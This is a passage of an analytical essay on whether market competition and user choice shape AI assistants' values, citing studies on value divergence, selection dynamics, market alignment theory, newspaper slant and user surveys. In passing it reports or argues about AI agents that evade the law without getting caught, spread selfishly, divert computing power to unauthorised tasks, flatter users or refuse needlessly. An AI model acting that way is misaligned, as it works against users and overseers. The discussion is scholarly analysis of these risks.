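Later studies also report convergence. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) put 3,000 everyday dilemmas to ten leading models and found correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between the value profiles of every pair. However, each profile adds up thousands of decisions into totals for only ten broad values, which can hide disagreement over particular decisions. The average profile of 47 human participants also correlated with the models' at 0.99, so the measure is probably too coarse to tell two models apart. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places models on a map of human values and finds that most of the leading ones resemble the same type of person, at the edge of the human range. It attributes this to training signals that favour the most positively framed human preferences, leaving the models close to what society officially endorses and far from the typical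 person.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked directly for disagreement among models. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to favour one value over another, such as a manager's request for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, then used Claude 4 Opus to rate on a seven-point scale how far each answer favoured each value. In more than 70,000 cases the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

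Some of the differences would matter to users. When one user asked for a birthday letter in the voice of their dead father, three Claude models gently declined, while most of the others were willing to write it. When a student asked for a short sorting function for a programming assignment, three Claude models offered to teach the student instead of providing the code. Claude models showed "ethical responsibility" more often than the others, Gemini and Grok showed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models favoured efficiency. The requests were designed to provoke disagreement, so the results do not show how often assistants differ in ordinary use. The models have also since been replaced. But *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a more recent comparison of one model from each of six developers, found that models still differed in how far they gave way when users pushed them to compromise their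 trained values, and in what they did instead.

These findings are compatible, since two people can both rank honesty above kindness and still disagree about whether to tell a friend that her novel is dull. Leading models seem to share a broad ranking of values but differ in how they act when those values conflict, including what they refuse and how much they lecture. Users therefore have a choice, but mainly over this kind of conduct. On questions where the models cluster, such as American politics in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, switching models would change little.

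Zhang and colleagues also found more than 26,000 requests on which OpenAI's own five models sharply disagreed, so a user who stays with one company can still get an assistant with different values after an update. Variety across the market also does not guarantee each person a choice. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred the priorities of leading models from the clinical decisions they recommended and found substantial differences, but patients deal only with whichever model their clinic has installed.

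Many people know the idea that assistants are all alike from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models were 71 to 82 percent similar on average, and some shared whole phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" in two advertisements for phone cases. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two answers to the same request will look alike to some degree. Even among answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent of pairs passed the original study's main similarity threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but without a comparison with human writers nobody knows how much is peculiar to machines.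 When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80 percent of the answers mentioned a river. But neither study measured values, and two assistants that choose the same metaphor can still treat a grieving son very differently.

### Spreading for another reason

In the example, C was the most candid assistant and grew by 20 percent, but it may have grown because it writes good code. The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction for such cases in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). He describes a toy with balls of several sizes at the top and levels below, each with smaller holes than the one above. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because the balls got through by being small.

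If C grew because of its code, average candour rose without anyone choosing it, so there was selection of candour but not selection for it. Price's equation still gives 0.009, because the covariance does not depend on why C grew. Some of C's new users may even find its candour rude and put up with it for the code. A habit that nobody wants could spread in the same way if it came with a popular capability.

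Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced such an effect on purpose in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They set up populations of 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their written instructions, and gave them long multiplication and subtraction problems for 25 rounds. Copies earned money for every answer. In one market they paid a fine for wrong answers, and in another they paid only for the amount of text they wrote. When a copy went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, using reworded instructions from one of the five most profitable copies. The researchers never told the copies the payment rule or their results.

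Fines for errors raised accuracy from 37 percent to 94 percent. Charging for text halved the amount written, as expected, but accuracy also fell from 37 percent to 10 percent, even though wrong answers cost nothing. Accuracy did not decline in a separate population with no payments, which suggests that rewording alone did not cause the fall. Models do better arithmetic when they write out their steps, so selecting for brevity also selected for mistakes. In the market that charged for text, some of the surviving instructions included the words "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs there, every copy left at the end descended from a single original, which shows how quickly selection can use up the variety it depends on.

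The setting is artificial, with one model, one kind of task, and an already known link between length and accuracy. Nobody has shown that candour and coding skill are linked in this way. But buyers care about price and speed, and a developer that makes its assistant cheaper by shortening its answers could easily also change how the assistant handles delicate questions.

A defender of user choice can reply that ordinary customs also spread this way, without people choosing them for their own sake. English became the common language of air traffic control and academic journals because of British and then American power, and learners picked up its idioms along the way. Boyd and Richerson's apprentice copies the way the cook ties her apron, although it has no effect on the soup. If values have standing only when people choose them for their own sake, then much of any culture lacks standing too.

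This reply is correct but incomplete. It shows that customs never got their standing from the way they spread. People accept a custom like shaking hands, if they think about it at all, because it does little harm and because they can drop it, alter it or argue against it without anyone's permission. Customs are also easier to adopt piece by piece. A person can copy a neighbour's recipes and ignore his politics, and the apprentice can learn the soup and tie her apron as she likes. Someone who chooses C for its coding skill also gets its candour, unless C's developer lets users adjust that candour. Selection among assistants is therefore more likely than selection among customs to spread traits for unrelated reasons, and the people affected have fewer ways to undo the result.

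### When selection works against people

Hendrycks expects competition to shape AI systems too, but he thinks the result will be bad. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are that individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He expects AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to meet all three quickly, since developers can produce many generations of software within one human generation.

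Hendrycks writes that companies will adopt the agents that get the best results, and that an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law". Firms that insist on the stricter rule may lose business to firms that don't. Over time, he argues, the most widespread agents will tend to be selfish, meaning that they promote their own spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He notes that a product may spread because it is useful or only because it appears useful. He adds that ideas can spread while ruining the people who hold them, citing Nazism, which led millions of Germans to their deaths.

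In the main reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that selection could produce dangerous AI if systems were to "go feral" and spread without people deciding which ones to copy, but they deny that this is happening now. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry writes that the evolution of AI looks more like domestication than like life in the wild. Farmers decide which sheep breed, and sheep have become more docile as a result. The argument has continued in 2026, after the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about AI that can evolve. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry says that the danger depends on whether a breeder or the surrounding environment sets the criteria for selection.

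Boudry is probably right about today's assistants, since developers decide what to train and release and can withdraw a model that turns out badly. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it weakens the selection claim. If developers are the breeders, they select the values, and users only influence which breeders stay in business. Users could be breeders themselves if they chose assistants for their values, but they could do so only crudely, since they subscribe to the whole assistant. Breeders who chose bulldogs for their flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, and users may know less than those breeders did about which traits they are choosing.

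Jan Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with who does the choosing. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden takeover or any single breakthrough. These institutions have served people partly because they needed them as workers, customers and voters. As AI systems take over more of those roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

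If people ask an assistant which AI service to buy, or let software route each task to the cheapest model, a model's market share partly reflects choices made by software. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) suggests that culture at large may be changing in a similar way, as AI plays a growing part in creating material, passing it on and selecting what people see. If so, cultural change would be a poor model for legitimacy even within culture itself.

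*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind because they assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people slowly lose their influence. The criticism is fair, since people who notice the loss could interrupt the process by passing laws or by no longer buying. But the selection claim would fail if software made most of the choices that now decide which assistants grow, and that could happen long before people lost so much influence.

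## When does competition push assistants toward what users want?

The claim that competition disciplines companies rests on the threat that users will leave. Collina and colleagues give the most precise account of when this threat works. They analyse a game between one user and several companies, none of which fully shares the user's aims.

### A doctor and two drug makers

Their example is a doctor who consults medical assistants made or sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants the patient to recover but also earns money when the doctor prescribes its drug.

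Each company first commits to a conversation rule, a fixed way of answering whatever the doctor may say. In practice, this is the trained model together with its safety filters and refusal policy. The doctor works out how well she would do with each rule and picks one assistant. Then a patient comes in. The assistant has information about the case that the doctor lacks, they talk, and she prescribes a drug. Her prescription affects every company's profit, including those whose assistants she didn't choose.

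As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and each is better for half of all patients. The better drug is worth 0.5 to the doctor and the worse one 0.4, so guessing gives her 0.45 on average. Each company values the outcome as she does, but gets an extra 0.2 when she prescribes its own drug.

| Prescription | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Average of the companies |
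|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, and it is the better one | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug A, and it is the worse one | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Drug B, and it is the better one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Drug B, and it is the worse one | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Company A wants every patient to get drug A, even those who would do better on drug B. If its assistant were the only one, it could recommend drug A to everyone. The doctor would learn nothing from this and would still get 0.45.

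Now company B enters the market. As long as the doctor prescribes only drug A, company B gets 0.45. If company B makes its assistant honest, the doctor switches to it, gets 0.5, and prescribes drug B to half her patients, which gives company B 0.6. Company B could do even better by being only slightly more honest than company A. But then company A would have a reason to be slightly more honest than that, and this continues until neither company can offer the doctor anything more.

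Competition helps her here because the biases cancel. Every prescription gives the extra 0.2 to exactly one company, so the average of the companies' payoffs is always the doctor's payoff plus 0.1. Collina and colleagues call the general version of this the market alignment condition. It requires that some weighted average of the companies' payoffs stays close to the user's:

$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and state of the world } y$$

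Here *u* is the value to the user of taking action *a* when the facts are *y*, and *U*ᵢ is the value of the same outcome to company *i*. The weights *w*ᵢ are zero or more and add up to one, *c* is any constant, and *ε* is the largest remaining error. In the example, each weight is one half, *c* is −0.1 and *ε* is zero. The condition doesn't require any single company's values to be close to the user's.

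### Why the guarantee holds

Collina and colleagues prove that if the condition holds, the user ends up at most 2*ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned assistant, one whose maker wants exactly what she wants. This is true in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no company could do better by changing only its own rule.

The proof works by contradiction.

1. Suppose the market is in equilibrium and the user is more than 2*ε* short of what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her.
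2. Any company could adopt the rule that a perfectly aligned company would use. The user would then pick that company, and the outcome would be the same whichever company had made the change.
3. Because the market is in equilibrium, no company would gain from doing this. Each company's payoff under the ideal rule is therefore no higher than its payoff now.
4. If that is true of each company, it is also true of their weighted average.
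5. The weighted average is within *ε* of the user's own payoff, apart from a constant that appears on both sides and cancels. So her payoff under the ideal rule, minus *ε*, is no higher than her payoff now, plus *ε*.
6. She is therefore at most 2*ε* short, which contradicts the first step.

A company may resist honesty because it profits from bias, but the companies cannot all profit from bias at once if their interests average out to the user's. In the drug example, both companies would refuse to become honest only if each already had a payoff of at least 0.6, for a total of at least 1.2. The total is always twice the doctor's payoff plus 0.2, so she would already have 0.5, the most she can get.

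Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who consults every assistant before acting, provided that any one of them could lead her to the best decision. The result also requires the companies to take account of each other. In their example, a judge hears from a prosecutor who values only convictions and a defence lawyer who values only acquittals. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict by default. The defence lawyer vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge then acquits half of the guilty and averages 5/3 instead of 2, even though the lawyers' interests add up exactly to hers.

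### When the companies want the same thing

The strength of the guarantee depends on *ε*. Suppose there is a third drug, a cheap generic whose maker has no assistant. Both companies are now biased against it, and the best weighted average misses the doctor's payoff by 0.05. The guarantee then allows her to fall short by 0.1, which is the full difference in payoff between the right drug and the wrong one.

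An interest that both companies share weakens the guarantee more. Suppose each company also gains 0.2 whenever the doctor keeps talking to an assistant after receiving its recommendation, perhaps because both companies benefit when doctors rely on assistants. Collina and colleagues do not analyse this case, but their condition can be applied to it. Say half of all cases are complicated, and talking longer raises the doctor's payoff by 0.1 in those cases but wastes her time and lowers it by 0.05 in simple ones. In a simple case she would rather stop, but each company gains 0.15 overall if she continues. Any positive mix of their payoffs therefore also favours continuing, so no choice of weights reproduces her ranking. The error *ε* is at least 0.1. A perfectly aligned assistant would give her 0.55, so the guarantee is only 0.35, less than the 0.45 she would get by guessing without an assistant.

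The user could lose out in this market. Suppose both assistants are honest about the drugs but never tell her which cases are simple. She always keeps talking, because that is better on average, and gets 0.525. A company that told her when to stop would attract her, but it would lose 0.2 in half of her cases and gain only the 0.025 by which she was better off, so neither company does it. In another equilibrium, both companies tell her, because neither could win her back by telling her less. Competition might therefore serve her, but it isn't guaranteed to.

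### Do AI models meet the condition?

Market alignment might hold because companies have opposed commercial interests, as in the drug example. It might also hold by accident, if every developer tries to give users what they want and errs in a random direction. With enough developers, these errors average out. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough, which comes to about 1,660 if the user has ten possible actions, the world has ten possible states, and the remaining error must stay within 0.05 with 95 percent probability. Fewer might be enough, especially with well-chosen weights, but today's market has only a handful of leading developers. The errors must also be independent, because errors that developers share, such as those from training on the same text, do not average out.

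Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of imperfect AI models comes closer to a target than any one of them. In one test, a language model told to judge by common sense stood in for the user and scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. Rewording its instruction a hundred ways produced a hundred slightly different judges. The best weighted mix of these judges had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single one. In another test, the target was the average rating people gave each film in the MovieLens dataset, and the best mix cut the error by 71 to 75 percent. A plain average did badly, and on the films it did worse than the best single judge. The user therefore benefits from competition only if the right weights exist, but she doesn't have to know them.

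They also used OpinionQA, a collection of opinion-survey questions with answers from Americans and from nine language models. A mix of the models again matched individual respondents' answers more closely than the best single model did, and the match generally improved as they added models.

These results support the idea that a varied group of models can surround a person's views even when no single model matches them. But the guarantee depends on the largest error over all actions and states, and the tests measured average error. In the ETHICS test, the judges were also rewordings of the user's own instruction, so their errors were likely to scatter around her views. More importantly, the tests compared models' answers to questions, while the condition concerns what companies want users to do. A company whose model gives balanced answers about politics may still want people to buy its subscription.

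Collina and colleagues also computed the outcomes of small games with up to six companies. The user never did worse than the guarantee, and usually did better. In most cases, she gained significantly when the number of companies rose from one to two, which is encouraging for a market with few competitors.

### One assistant for everyone, or one for each user

The drug example has a single doctor. In their follow-up, Collina and colleagues add users who disagree and compare two kinds of market. In a personalised market, a company can use a different conversation rule for each user, which is partly what happens when assistants remember past conversations. In an anonymous market, a company must use the same rule for everyone, as it does when it publishes a model for anyone to download.

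In a personalised market, competition protects every user if each company's payoff splits into separate parts, one for each user, and each user's payoff is close to a weighted mix of the parts that concern her. If one user were doing badly, some company could gain by offering her a better rule without changing what anybody else sees.

Under the same assumption, an anonymous market can fail every user. A simplified version of their proof has two job seekers, Asha and Ben, and ten vacancies, only one of which suits them. For each of them, applying to the right job is worth 0.9, applying to a wrong one is worth 0, and not applying is worth 0.1. A random guess is worth 0.09, so neither applies without advice. Company 1 gets 0.25 if Asha finds the right job and 0.75 if Ben doesn't apply, while company 2 has the same interests with the names reversed. Each company must use one public rule, so any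 advice it gives Asha also reaches Ben. A company gets 0.75 if it says nothing and 0.25 if it reveals the job, so both say nothing and both job seekers get 0.1.

If the companies can personalise, company 1 advises Asha in private and company 2 advises Ben. Both job seekers get 0.9, and each company gets 0.25, less than when both were silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by the economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, who showed that competing firms can lower their own profits when they are able to charge each customer a different price.

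Anonymous assistants can also serve everyone, but only if they meet a stronger condition: each company's payoff must be close to a weighted mix of the users' payoffs. Such a company wants every user to do well, though it may care about some more than others. Even then, adding one user whom a company would prefer to keep ignorant can undo the guarantee for the others. In a personalised market, new users do not affect the guarantee for existing users.

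Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. Adding models improved the fit to the groups' views, but some groups were harder to match than others, and "very conservative" was the hardest of the political groups. The error was 30 to 40 percent larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one. Coverage of every group was poor with most single models but improved sharply after adding one or two more.

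This counts in favour of personalisation, which critics of the industry usually treat as a danger. But the protection comes from competition. Collina and colleagues note earlier work in which a single informed party with a private channel to each listener can exploit listeners one by one. A company that personalises its assistant for people who will not leave is in the same position.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

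The user must be able to judge the rules the assistants offer. Collina and colleagues assume that she knows how well each assistant would serve her on average across all the questions she might ask, and that she then uses it as well as anyone could. They suggest that an employer might learn this in a trial before signing a contract. A user who sees a few dozen answers can judge whether they read well, but she will find it harder to tell whether an assistant slightly favours one drug. Collina and colleagues also prove a version for a user who chooses her actions imperfectly, but in that version she must report her beliefs honestly to the assistants and form accurate beliefs from their replies.

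The user's payoff depends on what she does and on the facts, and conversations must not change what she values. If an assistant can make her want what its maker sells, her payoff moves closer to the company's, and the condition may hold for the wrong reason. Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point in this situation.

Companies must also care about what users do, not about being chosen. That assumption is reasonable for a drug maker, but less so for a company that depends on subscriptions. Caring about being chosen can help the user, though. In the example where both companies gain from long conversations, suppose that each gained only from conversations with its own assistant. The company the doctor had turned down would then have a strong reason to win her over by having its assistant tell her when to stop, and the company she had chosen would have to match it. This would protect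 her as long as she could tell which assistant did this. If she couldn't, the company whose assistant merely seemed better would gain instead.

The proof also assumes that every company can adopt the ideal rule, which requires them all to have the same information. In the follow-up, companies may have different information, and the guarantee falls to what a perfectly aligned company could do with only the information they all share. This matters if one developer's assistant is far ahead. Its rivals cannot match the best it could do, so it can use part of its lead for its own purposes and still keep its users.

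Collina and colleagues assume that companies stick to the rules they announce and that each is already responding optimally to the others. They acknowledge that finding an equilibrium is computationally hard even in simpler games, and that assistants that change over time may need a different theory. A developer that attracts users with a candid model and later replaces it has not committed in the sense the proof requires.

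### When companies compete for users

Other theorists model companies that want only to be chosen, and find that users can end up worse off even if no company has an agenda. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies companies that predict something about each user and compete for market share. Its main example is about prediction, but is easier to follow as an example about taste.

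Suppose three companies each offer either blunt or gentle feedback, and 60 percent of users want it blunt. If all three are blunt, each gets a third of the users. A company that switches to gentle feedback gets the other 40 percent, so one of them switches and everyone gets what they want.

Then the companies learn to tell students from professionals, who each make up half of the users, and can set the style for each group separately. Among students, 60 percent want gentle feedback and 40 percent want it blunt. Both styles remain available to them, since 40 percent is more than a third. Among professionals, 80 percent want blunt feedback. No company serves the other 20 percent, because switching to gentle feedback would cut its share of professionals from a third to a fifth. A tenth of all users now cannot get the style they want from any company, although each company knows its users better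 than before. A single company that learned to tell the groups apart would have disappointed 30 percent of users instead of 40 percent.

Jagadeesan and colleagues show that in this simple setting with *m* companies, a minority gets what it wants only if its share of the group is larger than 1/*m*. Three companies leave out minorities smaller than a third, and ten leave out those smaller than a tenth. Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in image-recognition experiments, where better underlying models sometimes left users worse off once companies competed.

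The result assumes that users know which company has the right answer for them. This is odd for questions of fact, since someone who knows the answer has no need to ask, but more natural for tastes, since users know what they like. The result also assumes that a company must give everyone in a group the same thing. Like Waldfogel's argument about minority tastes, it therefore applies mostly to values the developer has fixed.

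Adding more products does not reliably help users. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) study platforms that license models made by others, as the design service Canva does, so that users can use only the models their platform has picked. In one example, two platforms use different models, each best for one half of the users, and the average benefit to users is 0.85. Both platforms then adopt a new model that is good for both halves, and the average falls to 0.84 because users lose the specialised models. The loss is tiny and the numbers are invented, but the example shows that a good new product can reduce variety in a market without forcing anyone out. Wei, Shi and Zhang also prove that if one type of user makes up a large enough share of the population, every platform can settle on that type's favourite model.

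*A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports a similar pattern in simulations with real data, where users often did better when the competing companies had cruder models. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) analyses a theoretical market in which two platforms learn from their users' data, so their recommendations improve as more people use them. It finds that competition does not fully align the outcome with what users want, whether the platforms keep their data separate or share it.

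None of these studies covers harm that falls on everybody at once. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a related case in which firms hand computing power to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks nobody authorised. Prices limit this because the remaining useful work becomes more valuable as agents divert more computing power. But prices limit it less if diversion raises the risk of a loss that everyone shares. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, their central estimates implied little diversion for now, though this is weak evidence because the AI models were in effect assessing themselves. These agents work for firms, not the public, but the problem of shared losses also arises with assistants. A user who picks the most obliging assistant bears only a small part of any loss this imposes on everyone.

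### Newspapers and their readers

Newspapers are the closest precedent, since they also sell information, have owners with opinions, and depend on customers who can go elsewhere. In *The Market for News* (2005), the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer ask whether competition makes newspapers accurate when readers enjoy news that confirms their beliefs. Their theory predicts that when readers share a belief, rival papers will all slant the news towards it, and competition will only make the papers cheaper. When readers disagree, the papers divide the market and slant towards opposite extremes. Someone who read all of them could piece together a balanced account, but few people would. They conclude that variety in readers' beliefs improves accuracy more than competition does.

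This seems to contradict Collina and colleagues, but the two papers assume that people want different things. The doctor wants information to make a decision, and a pleasant conversation is worth nothing to her if she prescribes the wrong drug. Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers get pleasure from the news itself and rarely have to act on it. People use assistants in both ways. Competition should push an assistant towards accuracy when a wrong answer soon causes the user problems, as it does when code fails to run. It should push towards agreement when the user asks who was right in a quarrel or which party damaged the economy.

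Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested how much readers influence newspapers' political slant in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010). They found phrases that Republican and Democratic members of Congress used at very different rates, such as "death tax" and "estate tax" for the same tax on inheritances, and measured how often more than 400 American daily newspapers used each kind. People were more likely to buy a paper whose language matched their own politics, and papers in conservative areas used more Republican language. Readers' preferences accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity accounted for far less.

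Newspapers probably provide the best evidence from any market for information that competition disciplines producers. Owners had the power to impose their politics, but they mostly printed what their readers would buy. This counts against the fear that a developer's employees will write their own opinions into an assistant. It is less reassuring about what competition produces, because the papers gave readers views they already agreed with as well as news, and four fifths of the variation in slant had causes other than reader demand.

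An assistant can also adapt to its customers in different ways from a local newspaper. A paper in a conservative town could lean right while one in a liberal city leaned left, and anyone could buy a copy and see its slant. A developer that gives everyone in a country the same assistant must choose one position for all of them. If it personalises the assistant, it can give each user a different slant that no one else will see.

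## Do people choose assistants for their values?

The selection and discipline claims both hold only if users respond to an assistant's values, as newspaper readers responded to slant. Most of the evidence suggests that people choose assistants for other reasons, such as performance and price. Politics matters to some users, though, and a boycott in early 2026 showed that a developer's conduct can matter too.

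### What users look for

In June 2026, Zou, who works at a company called Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an assistant in the past month (*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, 2026). Their main assistant, defined as the one that handles most of a person's tasks, was ChatGPT for 58 percent, Gemini for 25 percent and Claude for 7 percent.

The shares varied by task. Among people who used AI for coding, 33 percent used Claude as their main assistant and 39 percent used ChatGPT. If programmers pick Claude for its coding ability, their choice also favors its values, but not because of those values. Microsoft Copilot's share was about twice as high for work as for personal matters. Employers or schools supplied 72 percent of its paid plans, so many people on those plans probably had little say in the choice.

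Zou also asked which providers people trusted. Among those who ranked both assistants in a pair, 59 percent put Claude above ChatGPT and 66 percent put it above Gemini. Only 41 percent of people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 percent of its users. For ChatGPT, the share among non-users was higher, at 54 percent, and the gap between users and non-users was smaller. Using Claude may make people trust it, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it, and Zou acknowledges that a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, trust does not determine which assistant people use most, since Claude won every head-to-head ranking but was the main assistant for only 7 percent of users.

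Zou then ran an experiment in which each person made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, whether staff read the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimated how much people would pay to avoid each feature by comparing its effect on their choices with the effect of a one-dollar change in price. People would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to keep reviewers out.

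Of these features, only the absence of sponsored answers is a value of the assistant in the sense used here. A sponsored answer serves someone besides the user, so the $6.46 is a rough price for an assistant that puts its user's interests first. Human review and training concern what the company does with the conversation afterwards, and an assistant could say the same things with or without them. The plans did not differ in what the assistant refused, how candid it was or how it handled politics, and Zou reports no other question on these matters, so the survey does not show how much people care about them.

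Zou's dollar amounts are probably too high. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for between $1 and $500. In March 2026, half of users would have accepted about $11, up from a few dollars in July 2025. It would be odd if a typical user valued the privacy of their conversations as highly as all AI tools combined. The two studies asked different questions, and Zou's calculation left out the cases in which people took neither plan, but both questions were hypothetical. Only 18 percent of Zou's respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou's experiment is more useful for ranking people's concerns than for estimating how much they would pay to address them.

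Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the average value at $124.50 a month. This is much higher than the median because some people depend heavily on these tools, and about 12 percent refused even $500 to give them up. Across 115 million users, the average comes to about $172 billion a year, far more than users pay. People clearly gain from having assistants, but the amounts they gave did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The question also covered all the tools at once, so the answers don't measure what anyone would pay for one assistant's values over another's.

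*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) did ask about one value, the assistant's content policy, meaning what it will and won't produce. It surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly from technology forums, and had them rate content policy among nine reasons for adopting each assistant they used. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the only assistant whose users gave content policy their highest rating, at 3.69 out of 5. Only 26 people rated Grok, so that average could easily be off by half a point. ChatGPT's users gave their highest rating to its interface, Claude's to how well it suited their work, and DeepSeek's to recommendations from other people.

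Awan and colleagues also asked people to describe their biggest frustration in their own words. Of the 170 answers, 22 percent were about invented facts and 15 percent were about censorship or needless refusals. Five people complained that an assistant agreed with them when it should have corrected them. Refusals therefore bother a sizeable minority of enthusiasts, and a developer whose assistant refuses too much could lose some of them.

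### A boycott over a company's conduct

The clearest case of people leaving an assistant for reasons other than performance followed a dispute over military contracts. In early 2026, Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense for legal guarantees that it would not use Anthropic's technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration refused and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. Its chief executive said the contract included technical safeguards against abuse, but many people doubted this. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to drop ChatGPT, and on 3 March demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

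According to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), the campaign claimed that more than 2.5 million people had taken part. That total includes people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app, or shared news of the boycott on social media. Even if all of them had left, they would have made up less than 0.3 percent of the 900 million people then using ChatGPT each week. KTVU also reported a surge of new Claude users, which took the app to the top of Apple's App Store. That ranking shows that many people downloaded Claude in a short time, but not that they kept using it or deleted ChatGPT.

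Later surveys show no lasting collapse in ChatGPT's use. In March, 81 percent of the American users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed used ChatGPT and 19 percent used Claude. In June, Zou found that 86 percent of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 34 percent had used Claude. The surveys recruited different people and asked different questions, so some of Claude's apparent rise may come from those differences. But the results are consistent with many people adding Claude and few giving up ChatGPT.

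The boycotters objected to what OpenAI had agreed to do for the military, not to how ChatGPT answers its users. Someone who quit over the agreement may have had no complaint about ChatGPT's refusals or candour. A defender of user choice can reply that a company's conduct is evidence about its assistant. Users cannot watch OpenAI decide how ChatGPT should treat a vulnerable person, but they can see how the company behaves when a powerful customer makes demands. This is a sensible way to judge, much as people choose a mechanic by reputation, but it is indirect. It also puts pressure mainly on decisions that reach the news, such as a Pentagon contract, and little on small changes in how an assistant discusses immigration, which usually go unreported.

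### Do people pick assistants that share their politics?

Several studies find that people lean toward choosing assistants for their values. *When AI is (not) in your camp* reports five preregistered studies (the researchers recorded their plans in advance) with 3,293 people in the United States and Germany. Conservatives and liberals each put more trust in chatbots they saw as sharing their politics. Participants also trusted a chatbot more, and were more willing to use it, when the researchers made it seem more similar to them. But that willingness was a stated intention, and people often don't do what they say they intend to.

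On the social network X, users can tag either Grok or a rival assistant, Perplexity, under a post and ask whether it is true, so the two are equally easy to choose. *@Grok Is This True?* analysed more than 1.6 million such requests in English from February to September 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of those who asked Perplexity. However, *Fact-check?* (2026) notes that some users tag a bot only to mock whoever wrote the post.

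*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI assistants and later chose one to use in a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap was about 10 percentage points in the first task and about 20 in the later one. The payment should have discouraged people from choosing a politically congenial assistant only to express their loyalties. They may have believed that the assistant on their side was also more accurate.

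Across the experiment, 71 percent of participants returned to an assistant they had preferred before. Törnberg and colleagues' figures imply that about 77 percent of those who saw the assistants' brand names returned, compared with about 65 percent of those who saw neutral labels. Brand names therefore increased loyalty, but most people returned even without them.

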